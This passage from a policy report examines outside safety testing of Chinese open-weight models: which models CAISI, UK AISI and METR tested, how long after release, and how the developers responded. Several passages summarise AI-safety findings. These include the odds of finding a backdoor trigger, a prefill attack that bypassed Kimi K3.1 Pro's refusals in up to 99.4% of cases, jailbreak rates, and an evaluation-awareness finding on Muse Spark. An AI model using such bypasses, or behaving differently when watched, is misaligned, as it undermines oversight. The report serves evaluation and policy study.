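| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen, 2025 | No | No | No | Some tasks | No | Yes |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaks | No | No |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Ability | No | No |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No | Yes | No | Ability | No | No |
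| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No | No | No | Ability, hijacking, refusals | Refusals | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | No | No | No | Ability, refusals | No | No |
| CAISI on GLM-5.3, September 2026 | No | No | No | Ability | No | No |

CAISI gradually stopped asking the questions most related to rivalry, which were about narratives, cost and adoption. It asked all three in September 2025, two in December, one in May 2026 and none from July onward. In July it also published its first results on whether a Chinese model refuses dangerous biology requests.

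The tone also changed. NIST said in the title of its DeepSeek announcement that CAISI had found "Shortcomings and Risks", while later reports had plain titles such as "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro". CAISI's announcements about K2 Thinking, V4 and K3 quote no politicians.

CAISI might have focused on hacking just because models were getting better at it. UK AISI reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. A small center would naturally spend more time on hacking after that, whatever its reasons for testing.

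That explains the attention to hacking better than it explains the other changes. V4 and GLM-5.2 scored within about a point of each other on both of CAISI's science tests, yet only the GLM-5.2 report has a chapter on biology safeguards. But science tests do not measure skill with weapons. CAISI also published its V4 results only a week after the model's release, so it may have lacked time to test biology safeguards. A model's skill at hacking does not make its censorship less relevant to someone worried about Chinese influence, so CAISI must have dropped that question for some other reason, perhaps because hacking seemed more urgent and it had few staff.

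CAISI has continued to compare countries. Its chart of Kimi K3's hacking ability sets the best American models against the best Chinese ones. Its GLM-5.2 report also includes Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value, which had risen to $65 billion, about ten times its value when it listed in January. These financial figures are useful for judging a commercial rival but are of little use for assessing misuse.

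CAISI also published no test of autonomy, though a tester guided by catastrophic risk would probably want one. METR had made autonomy its main subject in 2025. CAISI's public work thus moved somewhat toward testing for misuse and kept the comparison with China, but it still did not cover loss of control. Most of CAISI's evaluations are not public, and these may differ, since the House Science Committee (2026) describes CAISI's job as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

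The Action Plan specifically mentions backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. CAISI has not reported finding one in a Chinese model, but ordinary testing would probably miss it. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^12 possible sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Someone with the weights can search more effectively, but still can't be sure that a model has no backdoor.

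### The same scores with a different purpose

In July 2026, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. It grouped models by whether the public could download their weights, whereas CAISI groups them by country. The choice of grouping made little difference, because both open models were Chinese and all the closed models UK AISI named for comparison were American. On the short tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6, as CAISI had.

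CAISI presented the gap as America's lead over China, while UK AISI presented it as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. If an American company released the best open-weight model, defenders would have less time, but America's lead over China would stay the same.

CAISI compared prices to see which country's models were better value for customers, while UK AISI used prices to estimate what an attack would cost. It found that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4, at the developers' advertised prices.

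The cheapest run isn't necessarily the cheapest attack, since a weak model may have to try many times. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then

expected cost per success = c / p.

For example, a model that costs $1.19 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts would cost $119 per success, while one that costs $85 per attempt and succeeds six times in ten would cost about $142. The 1% success rate is hypothetical, and V4's average run in UK AISI's test stopped well short of the end. But the example shows why a cheap, mediocre model can still interest an attacker. Its advantage would be smaller on a real network, where failed attempts can alert defenders.

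UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it did no special elicitation. If so, the results make the American side look better than it should in a comparison between countries, and defenders have less time than the report suggests.

### What national security adds

The best argument for citing national security as a reason for testing is that it gets tests done. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST $10 million and directed it to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's frontier models and estimate the gap with American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026). ABC News gave the same figure for CAISI's regular annual budget, so the $10 million may well be most or all of that budget. The servers, hacking benchmarks and staff the money pays for are just as useful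 for studying misuse.

The money can even support cooperation with China. A draft bill for the following year includes an initiative that would lead to "verification approaches for potential international agreements". Governments would need such methods to check whether a rival was keeping a promise to limit dangerous models.

National security officials also know things that a nonprofit doesn't. To judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, a grader has to know the right answer, which may be classified or too dangerous to publish. CAISI can draw on specialists from other agencies. It did not grade accuracy in its published biology test of GLM-5.2, but it could do so in a classified test.

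Attention from officials also matters because a company deciding whether to use a Chinese model is more likely to hear about a Commerce Department warning than a METR report. Congress has used CAISI's findings in its work.

### The House chairs' report and Chinese views

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which another House committee had called a threat in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

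The chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The comparison with Huawei is reasonable as a concern about dependence but weaker as a concern about spying. Network equipment carries other people's traffic and receives updates from its maker, while model weights on a company's own server don't send anything to China by themselves. DeepSeek's app does send users' data to China, but testing the weights would not detect this.

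Lutnick argued in 2025 that relying on Chinese models was dangerous because they were weak. The chairs now argue that the models are dangerous partly because they have become strong, citing CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They write that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Both arguments can be true, since a model can be a poor choice for a business and still be useful to a criminal. But officials gave the same advice after opposite results, which suggests that the capability scores had little influence on the advice.

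The chairs also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If so, this was a case of misuse, and their proposed restrictions on American customers would not have prevented it, because the attacker could still have downloaded the weights.

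Chinese officials have long objected to this use of national security. After Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology. He said this months before CAISI published its first report, but the objection would apply equally to Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI".

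Some Chinese researchers describe open models as a way to gain influence. The House chairs quote researchers at a state academy who wrote about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These researchers don't set policy, and the chairs had an interest in choosing such a passage, but it supports the chairs' concern about dependence.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, saw Z.ai's decision to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights as a sign that risk management in China was "becoming more sophisticated", according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The researcher thought it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. The House chairs, by contrast, gave Z.ai an annex headed "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", using the company's older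 name. A company with military ties can also be improving its safety work, but a tester interested only in rivalry has little reason to look for that improvement.

Testing models for national-security reasons can discourage developers from cooperating. A company has little to gain by sharing its model before release or handing over its internal results if it expects the US government to publicize the model's faults as evidence of American dominance.

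American models can also be overlooked. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-weight models while publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An American open-weight model that was as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to criminals.

### Results that don't depend on the motive

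CAISI's motives seem to have affected what it chose to test more than the results it reported. It published several findings that the administration had no obvious reason to want. V4 was cheaper than its American reference model on most benchmarks, K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, and no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. An agency that skewed its measurements to make Chinese models look bad would probably have omitted these findings.

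The finding about DeepSeek's political narratives depends much more on the tester's motive, because a Chinese agency could test for American government narratives and get the opposite ranking without either agency making a mistake. The cost comparison with GPT-5-mini is also weak, but the finding that DeepSeek is vulnerable to hijacking is stronger.

The hacking scores are the most reliable. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 agrees with that of UK AISI, which used its own tasks and was not trying to measure a national lead. For GLM-5.3, several testers got similar scores on ExploitBench, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Z.ai and Anthropic both had a reason to prefer a high score. Z.ai wanted to advertise the model's skill, and Anthropic wanted to warn people about it. Japan's AI Safety Institute sells no competing model, so its result is the most valuable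 check. It confirmed that GLM-5.3 was far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2.

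## Which models were tested, and how long after release

Since January 2025, outsiders have typically published their first test of a leading Chinese model about a month after its release. The shortest lag was 7 days and the longest was 95. These figures depend on what counts as a test, because somebody usually posts a jailbreak or a score within days of a popular release.

The table below includes a test only if the tester is a government body or an organization whose main work is evaluating AI. The test must have measured what the model can do in hacking, biological or chemical weapons, autonomy or deception, and the results must be public. Tests that measured only refusals don't count. The lag is the time from the day the public could first use the model to the day the tester published the results.

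This rule leaves out competing developers and companies that sell security software. Axios mentioned evaluations of GLM-5.2 by two software companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, on June 25, nine days after the model's release. Counting these evaluations would cut the model's lag from 31 days to nine or fewer.

| Model | Released | First counted test | Domain | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | METR, March 5, 2025 | Autonomy | 44 |
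| DeepSeek V3-0324 | March 24, 2025 | METR, June 27, 2025 | Autonomy | 95 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | METR, June 27, 2025 | Autonomy | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | CAISI, September 30, 2025 | Cyber | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | None from METR or CAISI | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | CAISI, May 1, 2026 | Cyber | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | None from METR or CAISI | – | – |
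| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | METR, November 2025 | Autonomy | 24 or fewer |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | January and April 2026 | None from METR or CAISI | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23, 2026 | Cyber | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | None found | – | – |
| GLM-4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | July to December 2025 | None from METR or CAISI | – | – |
| GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | February and April 2026 | None from METR or CAISI | – | – |
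| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | CAISI, July 17, 2026 | Cyber | 31 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | CAISI, September 17, 2026 | Cyber | 34 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Not checked | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | By August 2026 | Not checked | – | – |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Not checked | – | – |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | METR, July 20, 2025 | Autonomy | 11 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Not checked | – | – |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Irregular and Apollo Research | Cyber, deception | Unknown |
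| Mistral Large 3, Large 4 | December 2025 and October 2026 | Not checked | – | – |

Models marked "Not checked" may well have been tested. "None from METR or CAISI" is based on METR's list as of May 8, 2026 and CAISI's reports up to September, so it doesn't rule out a test by someone else.

METR published results for three of the models before CAISI did. CAISI's September 2025 DeepSeek report came out 253 days after R1 and 125 days after R1-0528. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after the model's release, but METR had added the model to its list of time horizons in November, at most 24 days after release.

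### Coverage by developer and by domain

METR, CAISI and UK AISI have published capability tests of five of DeepSeek's six models in the table, two of Moonshot's six and two of Z.ai's seven. These fractions depend on which releases count as major. For example, they exclude DeepSeek's August 2026 update of V4 Pro. There is too little information to calculate similar figures for Alibaba, xAI, Meta or Mistral.

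The gaps are partly deliberate. UK AISI says it chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model at its release. Testing a stronger model also gives a rough upper limit on its predecessors' abilities, but that test may come months after their release. When Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on April 7, it reported that the model had beaten GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on a hard software benchmark, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026). CAISI's first report on any Z.ai model came out 101 days later. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro within a week of its release, although Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 slightly above it. DeepSeek's fame may have influenced that choice.

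The next table covers the nine tested models from these three developers. It counts every domain in which METR, CAISI, UK AISI or the safety nonprofit SaferAI has published a capability test, even if another test came first.

| Developer | Models tested | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
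| Total | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Hacking tests are the most common, covering eight of the nine models. They were less dominant in 2025, when METR tested four of the five models for autonomy before any of the listed testers had published a separate hacking score for them. All four models from 2026 were tested for hacking first, and none of the listed testers has tested them for autonomy. The zeros for deception cover only these four testers, and other groups have studied deception.

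The only biology entry comes from SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model would answer, so it isn't included here.

SaferAI had more trouble with a closed model, Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Outsiders who measure the abilities of Grok or Qwen4-Max without the developer's help could have the same problem, but only if those models refuse as often. Safeguard tests are easier to run from outside. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request.

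FAR.AI also tested the safeguards of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. The paper was published on November 9, 17 days after the release date given in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would be especially useful, because Moonshot says it deliberately reduced that ability and no outsider seems to have published a check.

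Alibaba's models have had little outside testing for a developer of its size. METR's June 2025 report included Qwen2.5-72B, which was 281 days old, but not Qwen3, which Alibaba had released two months before the report. CAISI has published a score for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only on its test of Communist Party talking points. Z.ai ran Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, to compare them with GLM-5.3, according to the GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face. This counts as outside testing under this report's definition because Z.ai developed neither model, but Z.ai was advertising a competing product.

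### What causes the lag

The longest delay was CAISI's 253 days for R1, most of which passed before the center was told to evaluate Chinese models. The White House gave that instruction on July 23, 2025, when it published the AI Action Plan, 184 days after R1's release. CAISI published its evaluation 69 days later. Its reports since then have come out 7 to 40 days after the release of the newest model they covered.

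The delay seems to depend more on staff time than on computing time. METR reported in June 2025 that it spent about one working day on elicitation for each model, but it published V3-0324's result 95 days after release, together with those of five other models. Japan's AI Safety Institute needed about 74 hours for its corrected run of GLM-5.3, but published 77 days after Z.ai announced the model. The institute spent some of the remaining time finding out why its first run had failed, and it may also have started late.

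Broader reports take longer. CAISI published its report on V4 Pro seven days after release but tested only the model's capabilities and cost. The seven-day assessment of Kimi K3 was narrower still. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested agent security and safeguards in two domains, and finished its work on July 8, 22 days after release. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes the number of downloads a month after release, so it could not have come out in its final form within a month, regardless of staffing.

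Very large models are also harder to host. The minimum number of chips needed just to hold a model's weights is

chips ≥ (N × b) / M, rounded up,

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes used to store each one and M is the memory of one chip. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Z.ai made it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 without changing the architecture, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so GLM-5.2 should be the same size. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a format that uses one byte per parameter, partly on Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The weights therefore need at least six chips and fit on an ordinary eight-chip server.

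Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). In the same format it would need at least 20 chips, or three such servers. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce this to ten chips, still more than one server. Running the model also takes memory beyond the weights, so the real numbers are higher. But an experienced tester can evidently test a large model quickly, since CAISI set up V4 Pro on chips it rented and published within a week.

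Private benchmarks can also delay testing, because testers may not want to send the questions to another company's server. A tester that runs models only on its own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, can't begin until the weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI started testing Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but ran only some of their tests.

Official clearance is the hardest cause of delay to measure. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report nine days after completing the assessment, and those nine days made up 29% of the total lag. The report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of July 17, the day it was published, so someone was still editing it that day. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November and published the results on December 12, at least 12 days after finishing. Either gap could be due to official review or to ordinary editing. Clearance can't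 always be slow, because the two governments published their joint work on Kimi K3 within a week, during the summer when officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. Clearance may matter more for the newest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max both came out after CAISI's September report on GLM-5.3, and by November ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

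### Why the release of the weights matters most

A company that learns of a problem in a closed model a week after launch can still add a filter, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that developers of open-weight models lose these options permanently when they release the weights. At one point the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions, and deleting the page would not delete those copies.

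For an open-weight model, then, the lag after the release of the weights matters more than the lag after the model's first release. For most models in the table, both releases happened on the same day. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before the weights were due, and CAISI's GLM-5.3 report came out about 20 days after Z.ai released the weights. Of the nine Chinese models, only Kimi K3 had a test counted here before its weights were public.

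Moonshot and Z.ai have recently offered models as a service before releasing their weights. The gap was 11 days for Kimi K3, 12 for K3.1 Pro and about 14 for GLM-5.3. Outsiders had tested K3 before its weights were public, and K3.1 Pro was also available through Moonshot's service before its weights came out. Maier's claim that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures for K3.1 Pro until then is therefore too strong. Two weeks is long enough for a narrow hacking test, but not for an assessment like the one of GLM-5.2, which took 22 days.

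Z.ai used its two-week delay for tests by security partners it had chosen itself, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Before the delay ended, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion parameters.

### Testers in China

Chinese organizations also test models from these developers, and they cover more kinds of risk than CAISI's public reports do. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists the platform's four domains as hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform's first report was for the third quarter of 2025.

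On February 15, 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an updated risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory tested models for hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. An earlier version, which also covered biological and chemical risks, reported that no model had crossed the laboratory's "red lines", the thresholds at which it would call for development or deployment to stop.

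Other Chinese work is broader or less focused on catastrophe. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) is a set of frontier-risk tests from a group led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval, a platform that mainly compares models' general abilities, such as language, reasoning and understanding images, so its scores are of little use for judging whether a model could help with an attack.

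These tests change the picture of what outsiders examine more than of how fast they do it. Recent US and British government reports focus heavily on hacking, but not all outside testing does. Some of the models without a METR or CAISI report may have Chinese results. But periodic reports tend to be slow. If a monitoring report covers a calendar quarter, then for a model released on a random day, the quarter ends about 45 days later on average, and the report still has to be written. Concordia's first report could hardly have appeared before September 30, 2025, so it can't have shortened R1's lag.

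The Chinese testers are not all independent of each other or of the developers. Concordia helped write the framework behind Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, and the laboratory develops its own language models. In November 2026, Concordia and Z.ai jointly published a risk framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai. Concordia describes itself as an independent social enterprise and could still test Z.ai's models honestly, but its future results for Z.ai's GLM models will need more outside confirmation than its results for DeepSeek's models. The collaboration also gives Z.ai closer ties to the AI safety community than it had in June.

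### Tests that nobody published

The lags measure how long the public waited for test results. Governments may have known much more, and earlier. UK AISI disclosed in July 2026 that it had tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it reported only how far they trailed the best closed models overall, without naming them. The table may list some of these models as tested much later, or not at all.

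UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 but did not publish an analysis of the trends until its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of that work. Most of CAISI's evaluations are unpublished. The coverage figures are therefore minimums, and the true lag for any model could be shorter than the table shows.

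## How developers responded to outside findings

Governments can rarely force a developer to act on a test result. The developer may ignore the result, dispute it, publish its own results, or change the model or how it is released. A change that follows a finding may have another cause, so the timing matters, as does whether the change fixes the weakness the testers found.

No developer with few ties to the AI safety community is known to have changed a model because of a specific government test. Z.ai and Moonshot changed their practices after months of outside attention to hacking, and that attention probably contributed.

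### Silence

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a developer carrying on as planned. On July 23, 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks, as TechInformed notes. Moonshot could still have kept the weights private, but it released them on July 27, according to Forkast, and did so as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The weights came with a restrictive license, but a license does little to stop criminals, and Moonshot had already attached conditions to Kimi K2.

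Moonshot may have read the assessment and decided that K3 was safe enough to release. K3 was much worse than the leading US models at building exploits, so the results could support either releasing it or waiting.

DeepSeek is not known to have replied publicly to METR's or CAISI's reports. It had little to gain from arguing with CAISI, because better test results would not lift the Pentagon's ban on its models.

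### Public dispute

None of the Chinese developers is known to have publicly challenged a result from METR, CAISI or UK AISI. The best-documented dispute involves Meta and concerned general ability rather than danger. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, users complained that it performed worse than its published scores suggested, and some alleged that Meta had trained it on benchmark test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied the allegation within days and blamed the uneven quality on hosts that had not yet set the model up properly. Meta did not release the training data, so nobody outside the company could check his denial.

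In May 2025, the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were much more likely than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to produce child sexual exploitation material and dangerous information about chemical and biological weapons. Mistral did not dispute the finding. It said that it had zero tolerance on child safety and would study the report, but it is not known to have published any results.

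### DeepSeek's safety evaluation in *Nature*

DeepSeek published its fullest safety evaluation in its paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* on September 17, 2025. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek came out 13 days later, so it can't have prompted the evaluation. *Nature* had accepted the paper on July 17, six days before the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

DeepSeek's January preprint on R1 had no safety evaluation. According to *Nature*'s editorial on the paper, the journal's referees pointed out that the manuscript lacked information on safety tests, such as how easily someone could build an unsafe version of the model. DeepSeek responded by adding a section that compared R1's safety with that of rival models.

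DeepSeek tested R1's safety with public benchmarks and its own set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. The tests mostly covered harmful content and did not measure hacking ability or autonomy. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher when R1 ran behind DeepSeek's filter. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous content out of R1 and that further training could remove the model's protections. DeepSeek had therefore already conceded that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks when CAISI reported its result, though CAISI's figure of 94% was new.

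The referees may have known about earlier outside tests, since Cisco had reported its 100% jailbreak rate about two weeks before DeepSeek submitted the paper in February. Chinese regulation may also have helped, because DeepSeek has to test its public chatbot in China for harmful content. Regulation could explain why DeepSeek had tests to report, but it published them because of the referees. The referees could also recommend that *Nature* reject the paper, while METR and CAISI had no similar power over DeepSeek. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026 without having to satisfy a journal's referees, it published no dangerous-capability results.

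### Disclosures by xAI and Meta

xAI also published more after outside pressure, but the pressure wasn't about a test result. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission within days. On August 20, xAI published a model card and a new version of its risk framework.

European law explains xAI's decision to publish a safety framework at least as well as the outside criticism does. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 31, and the AI Act's duties for developers took effect two days later. xAI had also promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit and missed its deadline. The criticism may have affected the timing, but xAI probably would have had to publish something similar anyway.

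A later change to Grok had a clearer cause. In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image editing after users had made sexualized images of real people with it. Indonesia and Malaysia had just blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. Unlike most laboratory tests of hacking, this case involved public harm and an immediate threat to the developer's business.

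Meta included Apollo Research's unflattering finding about evaluation awareness in its own report on Muse Spark. Apollo's test led to this disclosure, but Meta had given Apollo access before launch, so the disclosure resulted more from cooperation than from outside pressure.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, four weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to assess and strengthen its safeguards. It opened its paid API on August 19, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026), and published the weights on August 25, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, from the Italian firm noze. Paying customers could therefore use the model for the last six days of the 11-day delay. Z.ai said it kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted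 security partners, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports.

The Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times describes three layers of protection for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*. The first screens requests before they reach the model, the second checks the purpose of a task while the model is reasoning, and the third is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that only this training would still work after it released the weights.

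For people who download the model, any strengthening during the delay could help only by improving the model's refusals. Later tests by Irregular and by Fasano and colleagues suggest it had little effect.

Z.ai carried out the safety assessments of GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model's Hugging Face page has detailed notes on how Z.ai ran its capability benchmarks but no results from the safety assessments, so outsiders can't tell what the partners tested or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result.

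The assessments are separate from Z.ai's search for flaws in real software. Z.ai worked with more than ten security teams on that search, including groups from Tsinghua University, Qi An Xin and Tencent, according to 第一财经's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (2026). The flaws went to China's national vulnerability databases, but the search doesn't show how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.3.

Z.ai also changed the license. Companies that host models for others and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The review is a weak protection against misuse because it applies only to the largest cloud companies, not to criminals who run the model on rented servers. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT License, without the review requirement. The requirement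 may have more to do with bargaining power over large competitors than with safety.

### What caused Z.ai's delay

Some evidence suggests that Z.ai paid attention to the government tests. It published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but for GLM-5.3 it included ExploitBench, which CAISI had used in July. Its comparison gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, in line with the 24% and 32% that UK AISI and CAISI had published three weeks earlier. Z.ai's notes explain how it ran GLM-5.3 on the benchmark but not where it got the other models' scores. It may have taken them from the agencies or from a common source, or run the tests itself and got similar results.

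But even after the delay, GLM-5.3 appears to build exploits for anyone who doesn't state a malicious purpose, which was the main weakness CAISI had found in GLM-5.2.

Z.ai had good reasons of its own to be careful. It wrote on Hugging Face that GLM-5.3's "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as training continued, and that surprise might well have led it to pause even without a CAISI report. Anthropic had also set an example by restricting access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai's program for vetted partners looks similar, except that Z.ai planned from the start to release the weights to everyone.

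Demand from security customers may explain why Z.ai delayed the release but left the model so willing to write exploits. According to 证券时报, 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products and operations by September 16, and Z.ai described security as the first industry to bring it large-scale revenue. Such companies often need working exploits. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after US models' guardrails had blocked its requests. Stricter refusals would have removed one of Z.ai's advantages over American competitors.

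Chinese regulation is a less likely cause of the delay. The mandatory safety assessment for chatbots mostly covers content, and the government did not propose export controls on AI hacking tools until October. Fear of American restrictions is more plausible, since Axios wrote on the day of the launch that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. But Z.ai's own test results and its competitors' example seem enough to explain a short delay, and CAISI's report seems to have been at most a contributing cause.

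Z.ai is not known to have replied to CAISI or Anthropic about their findings on GLM-5.3. 证券时报 covered Anthropic's post at length the day after it was published, but used only Z.ai's earlier statements for the company's side. The newspaper also softened one of Anthropic's main criticisms. Anthropic wrote that GLM-5.3 differed from other frontier models because Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards, but the newspaper paraphrased the difference as Z.ai's choice to make the model open source. It did quote Anthropic's bypass rates and its description of the safeguards as lax.

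Z.ai may have seen little point in replying because it had admitted before the release that it could not control how people modified the model. The risk framework it published with Concordia AI in November could be a delayed response to the criticism, but the collaboration may have begun earlier.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot went further than Z.ai by changing what its model learned. In October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular skills (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software as this training continued. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and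 earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's defenses on. The table gives the results in percent, along with scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

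| Model | Moonshot's exploit test | Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis' version of CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 41 | 58 |
| Comparison version, hacking data kept | 90.5 | No result | No result |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 64 | 95 |
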